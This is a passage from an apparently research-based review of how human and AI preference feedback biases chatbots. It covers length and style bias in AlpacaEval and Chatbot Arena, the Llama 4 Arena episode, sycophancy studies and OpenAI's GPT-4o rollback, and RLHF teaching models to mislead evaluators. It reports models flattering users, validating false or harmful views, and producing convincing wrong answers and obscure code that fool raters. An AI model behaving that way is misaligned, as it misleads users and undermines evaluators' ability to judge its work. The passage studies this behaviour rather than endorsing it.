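Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would have been if both chatbots' answers had been equally long. It splits each result into three parts:

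P(chatbot beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = model + length + question

The "model" part is how much better the chatbot is than the baseline in general. The "question" part accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The "length" part depends on the difference in length between the two answers. It levels off, so another hundred words have little effect once one answer is already much longer than the other. After fitting the three parts to the results, the researchers set the length part to zero and recalculate the win rate.

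Suppose a chatbot writes long answers and, on a typical prompt, has a model part of 0.2, a length part of 0.6 and a question part of 0. Its win rate is 69%, but it would be 55% without the length part.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been optimising for AlpacaEval's bias towards longer answers.

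The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The website's votes were not corrected for length, so if correcting GPT-4's judgements for length brings them closer to those votes, length probably influenced GPT-4 more than it influenced the website's visitors.

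#### Limits of the correction

The regression can only estimate the effect of length if the data include both long and short answers from a chatbot. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a chatbot always writes long answers, its results can't show whether it wins because of their length or because they are good.

Developers can also game the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only good answers about as long as the baseline's. Because the regression attributed the losses to short length, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that makes the regression attribute less to length reduced this to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected rate.

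Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates don't match what people prefer. In their study, people chose GPT-4's concise answers over its normal ones 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The objection is weak because the correction estimates the win rate at equal length, and people in the study were comparing answers of very different lengths. But the gap does show that developers should not use the corrected figure to predict users' choices.

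Correcting for length removes one known fault, but any AI judge may still reward other aspects of style. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether a chatbot behaves well.

### Formatting and the Arena

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, while Claude ranked lower than many users expected. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, reviews votes between the two models and notes that GPT-4o-mini wrote in lists with many line breaks. Claude also refused slightly too many requests, so style wasn't the only difference.

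LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, then adjusted the ranking for length and for markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed and that style had a strong effect. Like length control on AlpacaEval, the adjustment estimates how much style affects the votes and separates this from the effect of content. Unlike AlpacaEval's judgments, the Arena's votes come from people, so the bias can't be blamed on an AI judge.

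In 2025, after noticing that newer chatbots had become more expressive, the Arena extended the adjustment to an answer's emotional tone and number of emoji. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes this as a refinement of the original method. The operators acknowledge in *Sentiment control* that the analysis is observational. Better answers may tend to be more cheerful, in which case the adjustment would remove some credit the chatbot deserves.

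Formatting can also make an answer more useful. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a table can replace several paragraphs, so voters have good reason to prefer them. But a heading over a two-sentence answer adds nothing, and counting headings doesn't distinguish useful formatting from useless formatting. An experiment could do so by showing people the same words with and without formatting, then testing how quickly and accurately they could use the answer.

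#### Llama 4 in the Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417. Arena scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

An experimental version of the model earned this score, not the version people could download. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "customized" to suit human preferences.

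The Arena added in its statement that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). It updated its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

In those comparisons, Llama 4 consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. It had labelled the model "experimental", and the German technology site heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

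The Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user on X found it in 32nd place on 11 April, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Length and emoji may not explain the whole drop, because Meta may have changed other things about the experimental version. Still, the case shows that a chatbot tuned to win votes can differ considerably from the developer's main product. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmarks become easier to distort as they become more important.

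The Arena still ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, and its style adjustments let readers see how much of a chatbot's rank comes from presentation. The French government runs a similar arena, compar:IA, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that longer, more confident answers with more emoji may win even when the information is about as good. Some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting. The team also says this bias is hard to separate from what people genuinely prefer.

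### Do longer answers deserve to win?

Hu and colleagues argue that judges favor longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of content, which they measure with conditional entropy, a statistic that is higher when text is less predictable.

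To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in different styles and then judge the results against its normal answers. Answers repeated three times in a row lost more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, so GPT-4 was not simply preferring longer answers.

They also had GPT-4 write answers of five different lengths and compared each with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words:

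| Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

Longer answers did better up to about 700 words and then slightly worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

People showed much the same preference. The researchers recruited 25 people who worked in technology and knew language models well, and had them compare GPT-4's answers without knowing which was which. They chose the detailed answers over the normal ones 61.6% of the time and the concise answers only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 chose the concise answers 16.0% of the time, so these people were, if anything, harder on short answers than the AI judge. This seems to conflict with the evidence from the Arena that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do. The Arena's visitors and the 25 specialists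 may have different preferences.

The argument's weak point is its use of entropy to measure information. Entropy kept rising between the 708-word and 913-word answers, although the win rate fell. It also doesn't separate useful facts from irrelevant or invented ones, so adding three false claims about knuckle-cracking would have increased an answer's information mass.

#### Comparing answers of similar length

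Hu and colleagues also compared each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word range. In this comparison, people preferred the detailed answers 56.0% of the time, down from 61.6%. Their score lead under the Bradley-Terry model fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the advantage remained when the lengths were similar.

The researchers used the same method on three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chatbot, before and after DPO training. The training made answers 39 to 45% longer. It raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. When the win rates were converted to score leads, 53 to 67% of the improvement remained in the similar-length comparison.

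This result is much more favourable than the WebGPT result, where almost none of the reward gain remained. But Singhal and colleagues measured the reward model's score, while Hu and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts. A 200-word range also allows one answer to be twice as long as another, so length probably still has some effect on Hu and colleagues' result.

#### A small difference in the data

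Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) suggests that raters' preference for length can be very small. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. In most pairs the lengths were nearly equal.

The 16-character difference is misleadingly small as a percentage because the texts seem to include the whole conversation, and only the last reply differs. Raters may also have preferred longer replies in the helpfulness comparisons and short refusals in the harmlessness ones, so these preferences could partly cancel out.

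Even a mild average preference for longer answers can produce a reward model that follows length closely, as happened on the WebGPT dataset. In Oprea and Bâra's study, length helped modestly in predicting raters' choices. Their best reward model predicted 72% of choices correctly, and 75% when it was also given the length of each reply. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising the figure to 78%.

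### Telling information from bulk

Correcting for length can't show whether raters prefer information or bulk. A chatbot that knows more about a subject may write more for that reason and deserve to win, but setting the length part of the regression to zero removes that advantage along with any advantage from padding.

A better test would vary length and information separately. An editor could shorten an answer while keeping every claim, and raters could compare the two versions. If they preferred the longer one, they would be rewarding length itself, or perhaps a slower pace that makes the material easier to follow. A second comparison could keep the word count fixed and replace filler with relevant facts. Raters who want information should prefer the version with more facts, if they can tell facts from filler.

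Hu and colleagues came close to the first test when they pasted an answer three times, but even a careless judge would notice that kind of repetition. Ordinary padding is harder to spot. It might restate the question, list general considerations, or repeat the opening in a closing paragraph. In one of their examples, where the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words about context and nuance, while people preferred a shorter one.

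Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong, and raters who miss most factual errors will count false claims as extra information. Researchers would therefore need to check each claim and record how many were correct and relevant, as well as the total.

They could also measure what readers gain by giving one group the long answer and another the short one, then having both groups answer questions about the subject or do the task they had asked about. If the long answer won the vote but its readers did no better, its extra length would have helped them little.

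## Do people reward agreement and flattery?

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but this preference is mild in the datasets used for training. Most raters choose a good correction over a persuasive falsehood. Users rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side in a quarrel. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' approval to the reward for a ChatGPT update, then withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering.

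### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the features of an answer that predict raters' choices. The chatbots they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the preference data they examined, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, which was friendlier and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression:

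P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = the sum of (weight × verdict) over all features

The verdict is 1 if GPT-4 judged that A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. Each weight estimates how much raters rewarded a feature when the other 22 were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

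Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would win at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise similar one, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.24. If the starting model agreed with the user 20% of the time, training on this lead alone would raise that to 24% at β = 1 and to about 45% at β = 5.

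Agreement is sometimes deserved, though. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the chatbot should agree, and a rater who prefers that answer has made no mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore separates deserved from undeserved agreement. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and whether the claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, the grader judged a similar question, whether the agreement was inappropriate, and matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

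They graded comparisons from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset collected from raters in five countries to study differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

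Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not control for other qualities, so some of these wins probably went to answers that were better in other ways.

They argue that their results weaken the theory that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter, because raters often favoured agreement most where the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

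But the largest gap they list, 23.4 points, is for Chatbot Arena votes on moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters saw their jobs differently. Arena visitors may pick the answer they like, while people hired for a study of values may think harder about what a chatbot ought to say.

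If most users' claims in a dataset are true, raters will often be right to reward agreement, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not train a model on the data to measure it.

### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people would choose agreement over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. A chatbot instructed to deceive people wrote 4,096 agreeing answers for each misconception. The researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so raters faced unusually persuasive falsehoods. The same chatbot, with different instructions, wrote corrections that explained why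 the user was wrong.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all, and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored an explained correction above an answer that agreed with the misconception, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was only a remark such as "I don't think that's right", the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks because a bare contradiction isn't very helpful.

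Using this reward model to select answers reduced sycophancy, but much of it remained. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers had the reward model choose among 4,096 answers from the deceptive chatbot. At least one answer was truthful about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model picked a truthful one only about a quarter of the time.

Because the crowdworkers didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, the experiment measures how well people recognise a persuasive falsehood, not how much they enjoy hearing that they are right. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable, including two in the hardest group: that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that learning music helps your thinking. Raters who sided with the user on those may have been right, and the researchers admit that some of their misconceptions may be true.

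### Users who want to be in the right

People have a stake in the answer when they ask a chatbot about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how 2,405 people in the United States reacted when an adviser took their side.

In two of their experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every dispute used, the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

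The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
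| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving adviser more. When they wrote a message to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

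In one experiment, half the replies sounded warm and informal, and the others sounded neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People were reacting to what the adviser told them, so making a chatbot sound less warm probably wouldn't help if it still approved of everything. Telling people that a reply came from an AI also made no significant difference to either outcome, although they rated the supposed AI lower than the supposed human.

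People's preference for approval is harder to interpret than approval's effect on their judgement. According to an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being scolded as much as they liked being praised. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also had no tactful adviser who took the user's feelings seriously and then explained the other person's side.

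The researchers deliberately sought ambiguous quarrels for the live chat, so the disapproving chatbot wasn't necessarily right. That experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own behaviour, but the imagined disputes are better evidence that approval makes people's judgement worse.

Each participant met only one adviser, so none chose between two replies as a preference rater does. Their scores are more like the ratings users give their own conversations. A company that trained a chatbot on such scores would reward it for approving of the user even when most outsiders thought the user was wrong.

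### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward. It released the update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

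OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Simon Willison found this post "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account that followed, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage.

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes to how it handled feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

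A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than an honest one, while the thumbs-up reward scores it 1 higher. If thumbs-up data makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer still loses:

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

At 40%, it wins:

0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.1

Neither reward has changed, but training now makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

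Thumbs-up data comes from real users with real questions and costs almost nothing, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users rate an answer straight away, before they've followed the advice or found out that a fact was false. A user who believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis has no reason to give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that agrees.

#### Why the tests did not stop it

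OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

The warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

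The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and use, which reflect much the same user approval that the company had just added to the training reward. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do better on both the tests and the reward.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to testers' impressions and to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. In some cases, it planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when the effects of bad advice soon become clear, but a user can also be satisfied with a false belief for years.

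#### How much outsiders can confirm

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers users' complaints about the flattery, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model's behaviour. These accounts are good evidence that the update was sycophantic, but the explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI.

OpenAI called that explanation an "early assessment". To confirm it, researchers would need to train the same update with and without the thumbs-up reward and compare the results. OpenAI has published no such comparison. The DeepLearning.AI article simplifies OpenAI's account by reporting that the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In its longer post, OpenAI described thumbs-up data as one of several changes that may have contributed, and believed it had probably amplified the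 shift.

### Does sycophancy come from RLHF?

Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from human preferences, because they have found it at almost every stage of training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the early dispute. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, before any RLHF. The blogger nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's models of this kind and did not find it. Wei and colleagues then reported that sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.

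A model could plausibly learn to agree with people from ordinary text. People often talk to those who share their views, so an opinion on the web is often followed by similar ones. A model that predicts text well would then continue a liberal's message with liberal opinions and a conservative's with conservative ones, even if nobody had rewarded it for agreeing.

Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through its RLHF training and found some sycophancy at the start. Training then increased two forms of it. The model gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of N answers from another chatbot, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake less often. The result therefore also depended on the training method and the answers available, as the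 theorem of Shapira and colleagues implies.

The Claude 2 results also show that RLHF failed to remove sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away, whatever its source.

In more recent work on open models, much of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares successive versions of three model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In all three, the finished model was more sycophantic overall than the model that had only learned to predict text. For SmolLM3, most of the increase came in an intermediate stage of training, and preference training added nothing. For Tülu 3, most of it came when the model learned to imitate example answers. DPO then added another 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophical topics.

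The results depend on how the researchers define sycophancy. A narrower measure is how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user. On this measure, the text-predicting models already had high rates, and the versions that had learned from examples had lower rates in all three families. But SmolLM3's rate had fallen to 24.5% in the intermediate stage, and learning from examples raised it to 53.4%. Some of the early models' answers were malformed, so their scores are less certain than those of the later versions.

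Human preferences could have contributed even to an increase found before preference training. The example answers for open models often come from other chatbots, which their developers may have trained on preferences, so open models could pick up a tendency to agree by imitation. Meanwhile, open models' preference data comes largely from AI judges, so DPO's 7.2 points may reflect those judges' preferences more than people's.

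AI judges can introduce a preference for agreement by themselves. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed these instructions.

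For each of 20 qualities, the researchers trained one model on instructions that favoured it and another on instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the others. This gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to encourage agreement. When they picked 20 at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The small average gap therefore shows that a badly worded instruction can increase inappropriate agreement, but it is little evidence of how often developers write such instructions.

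Most studies have looked only at finished chatbots, as *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes, so they can't establish where the sycophancy came from. The evidence fits several causes better than one. Models learn some of their tendency to agree from text and example answers, and preference training can then raise or lower it. Human raters probably contribute, since they slightly favour agreement in two of the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. But raters also favour truthful answers, and on many prompts an answer that corrects the user gets the higher reward.

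### How sycophantic are recent chatbots?

In 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. Scores on such tests vary greatly among recent chatbots and from one test to another.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a gap in percentage points averaged over three kinds of prompt. On requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the chatbots' rate was 48 points higher, at about 87%. These rates exclude most of the replies, because most neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted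 those replies in other ways.

The chatbots approved 47% of the time when given statements that described harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

The 51% is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it sounds. The researchers allowed only two verdicts on these posts, so a chatbot guessing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The figure shows that chatbots and the forum often disagreed, but detecting a lean towards the user requires a comparison with posts where the forum had cleared the poster. A better test presents the same conflict from each side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes an earlier test of this kind, by some of the researchers behind the 51% figure, in which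 chatbots affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues more recently tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing, on subjects including facts, morals and the user's own work. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. So the way companies now train chatbots doesn't inevitably make them sycophantic, though we can't tell from the scores which part of the training made the difference.

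A low score on this test doesn't guarantee good judgement. The messages contain claims that are false, disputed or impossible to verify, and none that the researchers labelled simply true, so a chatbot that contradicted everybody would do very well. The prompts are also artificial and designed to elicit sycophancy, so the rates don't measure how often users encounter it in ordinary conversations.

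The chatbots agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Averaged over the 14 models, the agreement rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who seemed most open to it. Raters in the preference data also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to other views.

Inappropriate agreement also rose, by an average of 7 percentage points, when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had also noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in this experiment were synthetic and always fitted the question, whereas a real chatbot's memory is patchier, so the effect on ordinary users may be smaller.

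## Does training on approval make a chatbot more accurate or only more convincing?

Training on approval tends to make a chatbot more accurate on questions where the source of the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and more convincing where it can't. In the best-known experiment on this, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing and hardly changed accuracy. But in the experiment's reading task, the chatbot and the reward model seem to have lacked the information they needed to get the answers right.

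### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks for which they already had the correct answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The chatbot had to pick one of two possible answers to each question and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

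The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programs. After the models had learned from examples, the researchers trained them further in three set-ups:

- For reading, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
- A second reward model for reading had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem.

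People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

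| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

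Because correctness barely changed, the rises in approval and in evaluators' error rate show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving another wrong answer raises both rates, while approving another right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate, so the increase in approved wrong answers is about half the sum of the two rises. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is practically all the extra approval. With the Arena reward, about 8.4 of the 9.4 points went to wrong answers. In the other reading set-up, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, and evaluators approved fewer right answers than before.

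The evaluators kept trying after the chatbot was trained. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on its programs than before. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, so the rise in errors didn't come from a few gullible people.

#### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer, and the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its evidence seemed to fit, and its reasoning mistakes were subtler.

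After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer parts that an evaluator could check separately. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

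None of this requires an intention to deceive, since a wrong answer with a tidy argument could score highly.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on correctness. These became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the weaker rewards. Readers often marked these answers "not sure" because the models hadn't been rewarded for explaining themselves well. So the increase in persuasive errors seems to come from rewards that don't measure correctness well, not from reinforcement learning in general.

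#### How realistic was the test?

At 250 words a minute, a reader would get through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But crowdworkers who rate chatbots often work about this fast, so the three-minute limit is realistic for preference data, though not for a careful user.

The programming reward is further from ordinary RLHF because it involved no human preferences. The researchers argue that it was a good substitute, since their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being right did. Still, a developer with 34 tests available would be unlikely to reward only the two easiest.

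### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report a more serious problem. They had planned to build on the experiment, but their retrained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and judged that they no longer had enough text to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the chatbot's argument, not the passage. So the chatbot usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could judge little except how plausible the argument sounded.

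Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-style reward and gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the chatbot reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%.

To see how much of this came from access to the stories, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story made a very large difference. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in their rerun of the original code. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have mattered too, but the team lacked the computing budget to find out which.

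Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long sources either. That is true of some rating work, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot should also be unable to read the text it is answering questions about. The critics also point out that the paper doesn't mention these limits. The reading experiment is best understood as a test of training when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can check the answer, and it can't be used to judge how RLHF usually affects accuracy.

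The human results are harder to dismiss, because the evaluators did have the full passage and still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong after their training had become more convincing.

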